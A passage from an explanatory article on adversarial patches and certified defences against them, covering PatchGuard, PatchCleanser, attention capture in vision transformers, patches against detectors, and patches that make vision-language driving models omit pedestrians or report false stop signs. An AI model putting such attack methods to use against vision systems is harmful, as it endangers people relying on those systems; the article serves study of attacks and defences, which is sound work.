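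The cap works here because the patch reaches so few positions. Suppose it reached 20 of the 49 and removed the evidence for banana at all of them. The banana logit would drop to (29 × 4) / 49 = 2.37, and toaster would win with a score of 6 at each of the 20 positions, well under the cap. An attacker can therefore use either wide reach or uncapped scores to win, so a defence needs to limit both.

When Xiang and colleagues forced all of ResNet-50's local scores into the range from 0 to 5, its accuracy on unaltered ImageNette photographs fell only from 99.6 to 99.0 per cent. This cap removes the extreme scores that the attack relies on, yet it barely affects the network's recognition of ordinary photographs in these ten categories.

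A defence can also apply a cap one step earlier, to the norm of each feature vector, which is its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Local evidence is a weighted sum of those entries, so a long vector can give a very high score, and shortening it limits the scores for every category at once. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a defence of this kind, and the survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023) lists it among the responses to patch attacks. This should help if patches produce longer feature vectors than ordinary image content does, which would fit the extreme local scores in ResNet-50.

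### Narrowing the view and deleting the strongest region

If wide reach and unbounded scores cause the error, removing both should restore the right answer. PatchGuard is both a defence and a test of this prediction.

To limit the reach, Xiang and colleagues used BagNet, a relative of ResNet-50 in which many of the 3-by-3 weighted sums give way to sums over a single position. Each position in their main version depends on only 17 by 17 pixels. The number of positions that a patch can touch along one side of the grid is at most

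(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field and s the spacing between neighbouring fields, all in pixels. On a photograph of 224 by 224, this BagNet has 26 by 26 positions with a spacing of 8. A patch 32 pixels wide, about 2 per cent of the area, can therefore touch at most 6 by 6 positions, or 36 out of 676. The local evidence at the other 640 is exactly what it would be without the patch.

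To deal with the size of the scores, they replaced the plain average by a procedure called robust masking. It treats each category separately:

1. Set negative local scores to zero.
2. Slide a window, as large as the region a patch can corrupt, over the grid and find the place where the scores for this category add up to the most.
3. Delete the scores in that window and add up the rest.

The category with the highest remaining total is the answer. In the banana example, with a window of two positions, toaster loses both of its high scores and ends up with nothing, while banana loses two positions out of 47.

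An attacker who knows the procedure can't get around it by using moderate scores. Let t be the evidence for toaster outside the region that the patch affects, e the evidence inside it, and e′ the evidence in the window that the procedure deletes. The procedure deletes the window with the highest total, so e′ is at least as large as e, and what remains for toaster is

t + e − e′ ≤ t

Whatever the patch contains, the toaster category can't end up with more evidence than the untouched part of the picture gives it. The attacker can also erase evidence for banana inside the patch's region, and the procedure then deletes a further window of banana evidence. If banana still beats every other category after both losses, for every possible patch position, then no patch of that size can change the answer, even one made by an attack that nobody has invented yet. Researchers call such a picture certified,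 and a certified accuracy of 80 per cent means that 80 per cent of the test pictures are certified.

PatchGuard certified 83.0 per cent of ImageNette photographs against a 3 per cent patch, the size that made ResNet-50 wrong 99.1 per cent of the time. An earlier defence, Clipped BagNet, certified 45.9 per cent. It also used small receptive fields, but it only limited the local scores to a narrow range and kept them all in the average. Some of the gap comes from PatchGuard's special training, but Xiang and colleagues also point out that Clipped BagNet leaves the patch's contribution in the total.

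The recovered answers show that the uncovered part of these photographs contains enough evidence to identify the object, and that a classifier can use it if no small region can dominate. The evidence is also redundant, since deleting a window of 6 by 6 positions lowered BagNet's accuracy only from 95.9 to 95.8 per cent on average. These results come from a different network, however, so they don't establish that ResNet-50's local evidence would have been enough.

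Narrowing a network's receptive field limits how much a patch can affect, but it also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, when set up to defend against a 2 per cent patch, PatchGuard classified 54.6 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly and certified 26.0 per cent. Most of the loss in ordinary accuracy comes from the narrow field, since BagNet without any defence reaches only 56.5 per cent, compared with 76.1 for ResNet-50. A field of 17 by 17 pixels may cover fur or a wheel rim but not the arrangement of a whole animal or car. Within the BagNet family, wider fields improved ordinary accuracy but also let a patch corrupt more positions. On ImageNette with a 3 per cent patch, fields of 33, 17 and 9 pixels gave ordinary accuracies of 96.3, 94.8 and 91.5 per cent, and certified accuracies of 82.1, 83.0 and 79.8 per cent.

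### Covering parts of the photograph

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids this drawback by masking parts of the photograph and leaving the network's structure unchanged. Because the method works with any classifier, it tests more directly whether an accurate modern network can recognise the object once the patch is masked.

Nobody knows where the patch is, so Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal use a set of overlapping square masks, 36 by default, arranged so that at least one completely covers any patch of the expected size. Their formula gives masks 64 pixels wide for a patch 32 pixels wide. The classifier labels the photograph 36 times, each time with a different square blanked out. If all the labels agree, that label is the answer. If they disagree, the procedure takes each mask that produced a minority label, keeps it in place, and adds every mask in the set in turn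 as a second one. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, it becomes the answer. Otherwise, the answer is the majority label.

A second round of masking is needed because the patch may control most of the one-mask labels. If it stays visible under, say, 34 of the 36 masks, "toaster" can win a simple vote by 34 to 2. The second round tests whether each first-round label stays the same when another mask is added. If the first mask covered the patch, every second mask falls on a clean picture and the label should stay "banana", but if the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will cover it and the label will change.

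This also gives a proof. Suppose that the classifier labels the clean photograph correctly under every possible pair of masks. Then a patched version can't get a wrong final answer:

- The one-mask labels can't all agree on a wrong category, because at least one mask removes the patch and gives the right label.
- A wrong minority label can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks removes the patch and changes the label.
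- A wrong majority label can't become the answer by default, because the right label is then in the minority and survives the second round.

With a vision transformer, a type of network described below, PatchCleanser classified 83.9 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 84.8 per cent for the undefended network. It certified 62.1 per cent against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, a higher share than PatchGuard classifies correctly on unaltered photographs. For those 62.1 per cent, the network can name the object with any two of the large squares blanked out, which together cover up to about a sixth of the picture. So when a patch makes the network misclassify such a photograph, the rest of the image still contains enough evidence for the network to name the object.

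The proof fails for the remaining photographs, but an attack on them might not succeed. The proof may fail because two masks hide a small object. Certified accuracy falls as the patch grows, to 46.1 per cent for a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5 per cent for one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the picture.

PatchCleanser preserves accuracy but needs more computing time. With 36 masks, it took about 0.67 seconds per photograph in the researchers' tests. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to about 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3 per cent. Like PatchGuard, it also needs an upper limit on the patch's size in advance. Methods that only raise an alarm have an easier task. One of these, Minority Reports, certified up to 74.3 per cent in the same tests, but an attacker can force it to withhold an answer every time.

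### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replace PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one in *CertMask*. Their masks overlap so that the same number of masks, k, covers each possible patch; k is usually six. If the labels disagree and one label occurs exactly k times, they choose that label, reasoning that it comes from the k masks that removed the patch. They report a certified accuracy of 75.5 per cent on ImageNet with a 2 per cent patch, compared with 62.1 per cent for PatchCleanser using the same type of transformer. They also report far fewer runs of the classifier in the worst case.

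The two figures may not mean quite the same thing. The theorems that Lyu and colleagues prove about their masks establish how many masks it takes to cover every patch k times. Coverage alone doesn't determine the result of the vote, because if a patch made some wrong label occur exactly k times as well, the rule would have two candidates. PatchCleanser's proof, by contrast, directly rules out a wrong final answer.

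The evidence in a picture of a traffic sign is much less redundant. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign, with a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the picture. With normally trained classifiers, it certified only 1.7 per cent of the pictures for a small network and 4.8 per cent for ResNet-50, although the networks recognised 97.9 and 99.2 per cent of unaltered signs. This is because a mask large enough to cover the patch can also cover the symbol in the middle of the sign. The small network misclassified about 3 per cent of signs with a single mask at the border, and 50 to 59 per cent with any one of the four masks over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test set could be certified, since signs for 30, 50 and 80 look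 alike without their digits.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the same networks on pictures covered by pairs of masks, most often near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5 per cent for the small network and 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50. With the defence switched on, accuracy on unaltered signs fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points respectively. The signs were the same as before, so the networks must have learned to use parts of them that they had previously made little use of. Normal training always shows the whole digit, so it does little to teach a network to recognise a digit from only part of it.

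In the same study, actual attacks with digital patches at random positions reduced the accuracy of the normally trained ResNet-50 to 76.6 per cent. Adding PatchCleanser lowered it slightly further, to 74.6 per cent. With the new training, the defended network reached 85.7 per cent. The patches targeted the undefended network and not the defence, so the 60.0 per cent is the safer estimate of accuracy against a determined attacker.

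All these percentages describe test photographs with known labels. In use, a photograph may already contain a patch, and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that masking methods like PatchCleanser can't certify their answer when that patch has changed the model's label. PatchCleanser may well still return the right label. But to certify it without knowing the true label, a user would have to check that the model gives every masked version the same label as the unmasked photograph. After a successful attack the labels can't all match, because the mask that covers the patch changes the label.

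MRCert uses up to four masks at once. When the labels disagree, it looks for one mask that gives a label no two further masks can change. Finding one indicates that the photograph contained a single patch and that this mask has removed it. Zhou and colleagues report that MRCert certifies 35.1 per cent of ImageNet photographs with patches 16 pixels wide, where a leading earlier method certifies none. These patches have only a quarter of the area of those in the 2 per cent tests, so guarantees for pictures that may already contain a patch are still much weaker than the headline figures for clean test sets.

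### How a patch draws attention in a transformer

The explanation so far applies to convolutional networks, which give every position the same weight in the final average. Vision transformers instead combine positions through a mechanism called attention. They cut the photograph into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, attention updates each token with information from the others.

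For this purpose the network computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. Token i then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. This is the softmax formula again, applied to positions instead of categories.

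In a plain average over 49 positions, each position has a fixed weight of 1/49, so a patch can only dominate the result by producing very large scores. In a transformer, the weights depend on the picture, so a patch can also increase its own weight. In another invented example, a photograph is divided into 196 squares, and a query's match with 195 of them scores 0. If its match with the remaining square scores 10, that square receives about 99 per cent of the weight.

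In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) studied when a single square can capture the attention of nearly all the others. In a simplified model with random inputs, they found that three conditions make this easier: large weights for calculating queries and keys, long lists of numbers representing each square, and inputs whose average is far from zero. The first two amplify small changes in the patch. The third puts the queries in one cluster and the keys in another, far away. If one key then moves towards the queries, it becomes the best match for almost all of them.

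Trained transformers tend to meet these conditions. To measure the first condition, Lovisotto and colleagues computed the maximum factor by which the combined query and key weights can stretch an input. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, this factor was about 61, compared with 0.8 in an untrained network of the same shape.

An ordinary gradient search exploits this weakness poorly. When one attention weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, a slight change in the patch hardly alters the weights, so the gradient contains little information about how to change them. In the networks that Lovisotto and colleagues measured, the part of the gradient that runs through the attention weights was typically about twenty times smaller than the part that runs through the values. They therefore made the search also try to increase the match between the patch's key and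 the queries directly, before softmax. The gradient test in LaVAN had a similar problem, because a weak response to slight changes was a poor guide to the effect of a large one.

They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, placing a digital patch in the top left corner that filled exactly one of the squares into which the model divides an image, or 0.5 per cent of the picture. ViT-B classified 85.0 per cent of the photographs correctly without a patch, 13.5 per cent with a patch found by an ordinary search, and 2.6 per cent when the search also aimed to capture the model's attention. A better search method, which carries some of each step over into the next, reduced accuracy to 3.1 per cent without the attention aim and 0.1 per cent with it. On a version of ViT-B for larger pictures, where the square was only 0.17 per cent of the area, the same comparison gave 13.2 per cent without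 the aim and 1.9 per cent with it. The aim made less difference for DeiT-B, a transformer of similar design but different training, where accuracy fell from 16.8 to 13.1 per cent, so attention capture matters more in some networks than in others.

With the better search, the same corner patch left ResNet-50 with 49.0 per cent accuracy, and all the transformers in the comparison did worse. Lovisotto and colleagues caution that a patch in the centre could do more damage to a convolutional network. This fits Xiang and colleagues' observation that positions in ResNet-50 respond mostly to the middle of their receptive fields, so a corner patch is far from most of them. Distance in the image does not limit a transformer's attention in this way.

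The clearest evidence that attention capture can cause errors by itself comes from DETR, an object detector that passes the output of a convolutional network to a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues searched for patches that would draw the attention of the first transformer layer to one position out of at least 625, ignoring the detector's answers. On 100 photographs of everyday scenes, a corner patch covering less than 0.64 per cent of the picture lowered one version of DETR's score from 54.4 to 2.1, where 100 is perfect detection. A patch designed in the usual way, to produce wrong answers, lowered it only to 31.8. The scores excluded objects mostly covered by the patch, so the detector was missing objects elsewhere in the scene. The effect was weaker in a version with a smaller convolutional network, which scored 29.5 with the attention patch and 34.9 with the usual kind.

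Just as a defence can cap local scores, it can limit how much attention one square receives. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* lists a 2023 defence that does this by restricting token attention in vision transformers. Masking the input also works. The transformer in PatchCleanser had the same basic design as ViT-B and was the best of the three kinds of network tested there, with 62.1 per cent certified on ImageNet compared with 53.0 for a ResNet. PatchCleanser's networks had some training with blanked-out squares, so the comparison with Lovisotto and colleagues is not exact. Still, this design recognises objects very well when large squares are missing, even though one square in a corner can mislead it almost completely.

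## Whether the error comes from having to give one label

The photograph with the toaster sticker shows a banana, a notebook and the sticker on a table, but an image classifier has to choose a single label, so it must leave something out. If the sticker looks more like a toaster than the banana looks like a banana, "toaster" may be a reasonable choice, and the fault would lie in asking for only one label. The error would then tell us little about how the network weighs evidence.

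Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works through its salience. They reason that a training photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn to report the most salient item. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, say that the attack relies to some extent on placing a high-confidence "deep net toaster" in the picture, which overrides the other categories even if people see no toaster there.

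Softmax makes the effect look more drastic than it may be. Suppose the banana logit is 10 and a patch raises the toaster logit from 4 to 15. If these are the only two categories, the probability of banana drops from 99.8 per cent to 0.7 per cent, although the network's evidence for a banana is unchanged.

A detector can report every object in a scene, and a segmentation model gives a category to every pixel, so neither has to choose a single label. Brown and colleagues therefore expected such models to label the patch "toaster" without changing their labels for the rest of the picture. That would still be a mistake, since people can see that the patch looks like a toaster without taking it for one, but it would be a much smaller mistake than missing the banana.

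### What a detector can report

A detector works by scoring a large number of candidate boxes. YOLO divides the picture into a grid, and each cell proposes several boxes. For every box, the network computes an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains any object at all, and a set of category probabilities that assume it does. The box's score for a category is

P(object) × P(category | object)

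The detector discards low-scoring boxes and near-duplicates of higher-scoring ones. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. It first evaluates nine boxes of different sizes and shapes at every position of a coarse grid and keeps those that probably contain an object. It then assigns a category to each remaining box.

Raising the probability of one category therefore lowers the others only within the same box, so a toaster in the corner does not reduce the probability of a banana in the middle.

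Researchers usually measure detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A detector loses points for missing real objects and for reporting objects that aren't there, so a patch can lower the mAP by causing false reports, without hiding anything.

### Patches made for detectors

In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) ran Faster R-CNN on a scene containing the toaster patch, and it still recognised all the objects correctly. This supports the prediction only weakly. Brown and colleagues had made the patch to fool classifiers, so the result may only show that the patch has no effect on detectors. Liu and colleagues point out that Faster R-CNN classifies roughly 20,000 regions, far more than the toaster patch can affect. A fair test needs a patch made to fool a detector.

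They made one by setting the search's target output to a single box around the patch. On Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 object categories, a square patch 20 pixels wide in the top left corner lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1 to 0.98 when the target label was "tv", but only to 33.5 when it was "boat". The regions the detector picked out as likely objects clustered on the patch. The detector seemed to detect the patch and miss everything else, which contradicts the prediction.

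Lee and Kolter found a serious flaw in this experiment, which was that the search had not kept pixel values within the valid range for an image. They repeated it on YOLOv3 with valid values and a larger patch, and the mAP fell only from 55.4 to 39.6. The detector often detected the patch with high confidence while still detecting the other objects, much as Brown and colleagues had expected. Lee and Kolter suspect that the search caused this result. The patch sits in one cell of the grid, so the loss becomes small once the detector recognises the patch there, even if it still detects the other objects.

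They then dropped the patch's own label and searched for a pattern that increased the detector's error on the real objects. This patch covered between 4 and 8 per cent of the picture and, with valid pixel values and random positions, lowered the mAP to 13.8. A copy on ordinary printer paper also suppressed detections in live webcam video, though it had less effect on objects further away from it. A patch can therefore hide other objects when it is designed to, although one designed to be recognised mostly just gets recognised.

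### Counting only the damage elsewhere

Some of the drop to 13.8 could still come from false reports. *Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by counting detections. It compares the number of objects that YOLOv3 reported in 5,000 photographs with a patch covering 5.8 per cent of the picture and with a plain white square there instead. The white square accounts for any objects that the patch covers, and a false report on the patch would add to the count, making the attack look weaker. The patch, which was made by a search over random positions, removed 73.5 per cent of the detections on average. A patch made for a single position removed 95 per cent there, but only about 18 per cent when shifted by as little as one pixel.

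In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) designed their experiment to rule out salience as the cause of the patch's effect. They placed a patch covering less than 6 per cent of the picture in the top left corner and used only photographs in which it touched no object of the category under attack. They also deleted false detections at the patch before computing the score, so the patch could not succeed just by being the most striking thing in the picture. They optimised the patch only to lower the probability of the correct category where the real objects were, not to change objectness.

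A patch tailored to each photograph lowered YOLOv2's mAP from 76.0 to 55.4. A white square, random noise and an out-of-context patch in the same place each changed it by no more than about 0.3 points. The tailored patch lowered the score by about 35 points for aeroplanes and trains but only 5 for dining tables. The researchers also tried to make the detector give the real objects a chosen wrong label, using photographs that contained nothing of that category. The score for the wrong label rose from 0 to 18.6. This effect is modest, but on the salience explanation a patch in the corner shouldn't relabel other objects at all.

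Saha and colleagues think the detector uses the whole scene as evidence about each object. This often helps, since a runway makes an aeroplane more likely, but it also lets a patch in the corner affect a box on the other side of the picture. To test this, they varied how much the detector could use an object's surroundings and made new patches against each version. This time, a single patch had to work on all photographs of a category.

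| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP without patch | mAP with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.85 | 56.24 |
| Trained on scenes with out-of-place objects pasted in | 65.67 | 60.35 |
| Trained with a penalty on influence from outside the box | 76.09 | 64.84 |
| Smaller receptive fields | 59.55 | 59.57 |

The patch had no effect on the detector with small receptive fields, presumably because most of its boxes no longer depended on the corner. That detector was 17 points worse on ordinary photographs, a trade-off like the one in BagNet. The penalty lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than a point and prevented over 40 per cent of the damage from the patch. Both results support the explanation from context. All four detectors could report any number of objects, so the differences between them can't come from having to choose one label.

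Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Carpet-bombing patch*, removed the labels from the search altogether. Their program used only the encoder, the part of a network that turns pixels into features, and looked for the patch that maximised

Σₖ ‖(fₖ(x′) − fₖ(x)) ⊙ m‖

Here fₖ(x) is the grid of values of feature k for the original picture, and fₖ(x′) is the same grid for the patched one. The mask m is 0 at the patch and 1 everywhere else, so changes at the patch are not counted. The search disturbs the features in the rest of the picture as much as possible, using no information about categories or boxes.

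Labarbarie and colleagues tested YOLOv2 with a patch of the same size and in the same position as Saha and colleagues had used, and discarded every detection that overlapped it. The mAP fell from 72.8 to 59.0. The attack by Saha and colleagues, which does use the labels, lowered it to 52.3 in the same set-up. Labarbarie and colleagues also tested a segmentation model on street scenes, with a larger patch in the middle of the picture. Excluding the patch's own pixels, the score for overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 69.0 to 43.1. Both models did worse outside the patch, where Brown and colleagues had expected no effect.

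The same method, using a 50 by 50 pixel patch in the corner, lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a classifier, from 76.1 to 0.7 per cent. The damage was much greater here, perhaps partly because a classifier has to give one answer for the whole picture. The comparison is rough, because the networks, patches and scores all differ, but it suggests that having to give a single label makes a patch more harmful and is not the only cause of the harm.

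### Errors about a single object

The salience explanation works best for a patch that lies beside the object and gets its own label. Examples are the toaster sticker and the stickers that made detectors report a stop sign where there was none, since a detector that mistakes a pattern for a stop sign only adds an item to its list of detected objects.

Having to give one label doesn't explain why a detector would leave a person out of its list of detected objects. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch for a cardboard square about 40 centimetres wide, held in front of the body. Their program pasted the patch onto people in photographs, with random changes of size, angle and brightness, and searched for patterns that lowered the scores the detector YOLOv2 gave those people. The researchers then tested the patch on new photographs and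 counted how many of the people YOLOv2 detected without a patch were still detected with one.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the "person" probability | 77.6% |
| Lowers the "person" probability times objectness | 39.3% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.5% |

Random noise hid about 13 per cent of people, so covering part of the body explains some of the effect, but not most of it. One patch from the search that combined both scores looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues remark that "teddy bear" seemed to overpower "person". This fits the salience explanation, because categories compete within a box. But the most effective search lowered the detector's estimate that the box contained any object, without aiming at a rival category, even though the box still contained a person holding a colourful board.

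Printed boards also worked quite well on video, as long as the person held them in the right place. The patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, so a patch that hides someone from one detector may not work on another.

The stop-sign stickers are a different kind of counterexample. The cropped pictures contained one main object, the stop sign, so there was one correct label. They contained no speed-limit sign that the classifier could have found more salient. A person listing everything in the crop would mention a stop sign and some stickers. Saying that the network treats the stickers as a highly salient "Speed Limit 45" only restates that it gives them too much weight.

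Letting the face recognition system list everyone in the picture wouldn't prevent the error with the eyeglass frames either. The picture shows only one face, so the list would have one name, and that name would be wrong.

Even for the toaster sticker, having to give one label can explain why the banana goes unmentioned, but not why the patch, a colourful disc, worked much better than a picture of a real toaster.

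### Descriptions in sentences

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, have even more freedom in their answers than detectors. Many could describe a banana on a table next to a sticker that looks a bit like a toaster. If the error came only from having to give one label, a patch might add a false item to their descriptions but shouldn't remove true ones.

Some of the recent evidence can't settle this, because the models were again asked for one answer. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) altered about 1 per cent of the area of each of 992 street photographs and asked models to describe the main object likely to influence the car's next decision. GPT-4o reported a non-existent stop sign in 40.3 per cent of the scenes, GPT-4.1 in 26.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 14.5 per cent. A model that named a false stop sign as the main object might still have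 listed everything else correctly if asked. The patches were also much fainter than a toaster sticker, because the method could change each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 255. Newer models have since replaced these three.

A caption can mention more than a single label can, although ten words still leave out most of the scene. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) attacked BLIP, a captioning model from 2022, by changing a few of the 577 small squares it divides a picture into. With three squares changed and "bottle" as the target, one caption read "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", which looks like an ordinary description with an extra item. With seven squares, or 1.2 per cent of the picture, the attack produced the target in 94 to 96 per cent of cases. Success with the word "dough" rose from 24 per cent with three squares to 86 per cent with seven. Parekh had full access to the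 model, changed the pictures digitally and tested on only 50 images from a new dataset, so the result shows what is possible in one older model.

*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch for infrared images that moves a picture's features away from those typical of its true category, without imitating anything else. The patch lowered captioning scores by 15 to 20 points across several models and also made the models worse at answering questions about the pictures.

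The clearest omissions come from a test in a driving simulator. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put a patch on the advertising panel of a bus shelter in a scene where a pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car. They searched the models' descriptions for words such as "pedestrian" and "person". Without the patch, three driving models mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3, 89.7 and 94.6 per cent of frames. With the patch, those rates fell to 21.2, 34.8 and 48.2 per cent.

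Lack of space can't easily explain this, since a driving model should mention a pedestrian in the car's path before almost anything else. The descriptions also remained fluent, and some contained false statements as well as omissions, including one that began "The road ahead is clear". The search had steered the models towards a sentence of that kind, but the patch was on a bus shelter, and the models could have mentioned both the advertisement and the pedestrian.

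## What the patterns contain

The toaster patch works better than a photograph of a real toaster, so it does more than depict a toaster. Nobody chose its contents, because a search produced it by adjusting pixels to raise a score. There are three broad accounts of what such a search finds.

A patch may contain exaggerated versions of features that people also use. If so, people should see some likeness to the target, and ordinary objects with the same features should cause similar errors. The patch should also work on other networks, because any good network needs such features.

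Alternatively, a patch may contain patterns that occur with the category in photographs but mean nothing to people. These patterns should transfer to other networks trained on similar photographs. A new network trained only on such patterns should even be able to learn something true about toasters.

The pattern may instead be an artefact that exploits a quirk of one network's weights and has no basis in the data. If so, it should fail on a separately trained network, and a new network trained on it should learn nothing about real photographs.

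### Useful and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the most influential version of the idea that the patterns are real but meaningless to people. Their definitions cover the simplest case, with two categories and a label y that is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that over the whole dataset its average is 0 and its average square is 1. The feature is useful if, for some ρ above 0,

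E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over labelled images. In other words, f tends to be positive for one category and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if, for some γ above 0,

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes that an attacker may make to x, and the minimum corresponds to the most harmful one. (Strictly, the definition uses the infimum, because there may be no single worst change.) A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. It helps with ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse what it indicates.

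Everything in the second condition depends on Δ. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows this for features that are weighted sums of pixels, f(x) = Σ aᵢxᵢ, when the attacker may make any change up to a certain size. The left-hand side then splits into two parts:

E[y · f(x)] − max over δ of f(δ)

The first part is the feature's usefulness. The second is the furthest a permitted change can push the feature, which does not depend on the photographs. A different set of permitted changes can make a robust feature non-robust.

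In real networks, extreme local scores can cause a feature that withstands slight noise to fail against a patch. Suppose a network scores 100 positions in a photograph, giving each +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the feature f(x) is the average score. If y is the correct label, also +1 or −1, then y · f(x) is 1 on clean photographs. A small perturbation that shifts every score by at most 0.1 leaves y · f(x) at 0.9 or more, so the feature is robust to it. A patch reaches only three positions but can push each of their scores to 100 in the wrong direction. This lowers y · f(x) to (97 − 300) / 100, or about −2, and the feature indicates the wrong animal.

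A feature can also withstand a patch but fail under a faint change to the whole picture. Suppose cat photographs are slightly brighter than dog photographs at every position, and the feature is a majority vote over 100 positions. A faint darkening of the whole picture reverses every vote, while a patch over three positions changes only three. "Non-robust" therefore means non-robust against a particular set of changes. Ilyas and colleagues experimented with small perturbations, which can hold only features that slight changes can alter. A visible patch doesn't have this limit and could even contain a plain picture of the target.

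### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial patterns carry real information about categories by training networks on pictures in which little else could help predict the label. For each photograph in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, they picked a target category, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network report that category, and changed the label to match. A person would see, for instance, a cat labelled "dog" and think the label was a mistake. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

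With target categories chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of normal photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, each category had one fixed wrong label, so all cats might be labelled as dogs. A network that learned from the visible animals would then classify real cats as dogs. The new network still classified 43.7 per cent of normal photographs correctly, so it must have learned to recognise real cats mostly from perturbations on pictures of other things.

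The researchers also built the opposite kind of training set, which kept mainly the features used by a network already resistant to small perturbations. Normal training on this set produced a fairly resistant network, so the fragility depends on the data as well as the training method.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. After training on the randomly labelled pictures, a simple classifier that could use only robust features reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on normal photographs, so such traces explain part of the 63.3 per cent result. After training on the fixed wrong labels, it reached 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7 per cent result is better evidence than the 63.3 per cent one.

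Goh also found that the definition is flawed because it counts a mixture of a robust, useful feature and an easily disturbed, useless one as useful and non-robust, although the mixture contains no hidden pattern. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that their definition allows this but argued that their experiment rules it out. With fixed wrong labels, a perturbation would flip only the useless part. The useful part would stay tied to the wrong label, so the new network would do badly on normal photographs.

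The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who set out to make perturbations with no basis in the data. The search used one network f as its victim and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, which had the same design but different random starting weights. It minimised

L(f, x, wrong label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, right label)

so that the picture would fool the victim while the other ten still classified it correctly. These perturbations fooled the victim 98.6 per cent of the time, about as often as ordinary ones. On a freshly trained network they succeeded 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary ones. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels, the new network got only 2.5 per cent of normal photographs right. It had learned from the visible objects instead, and gave the shifted label 75.9 per cent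 of the time.

Nakkiran also built a classification problem with no fragile pattern in the data. Each image was all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple rule based on brightness would withstand a change of 0.9 in every pixel. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

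Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never denied that adversarial examples can be bugs. They had claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because some adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the category. They also pointed out that the perturbations that failed to transfer were the same ones from which a new network learned nothing, as their account predicts. The two sides agree that both kinds of adversarial example exist and that the kind an attacker gets depends on how the search works.

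Later work has made the accounts harder to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually occur alongside larger ones people can interpret. For example, a non-robust feature might respond to the fine texture of fur, and a robust one to the whole animal. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. On that view, the features may be genuine even though the interference is a by-product of the network.

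*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may miss the useful patterns in small perturbations because human eyesight is less acute, or because people can't grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. These explanations apply less easily to a patch, because its pattern is strong and in one place.

### Patterns that must work on many pictures

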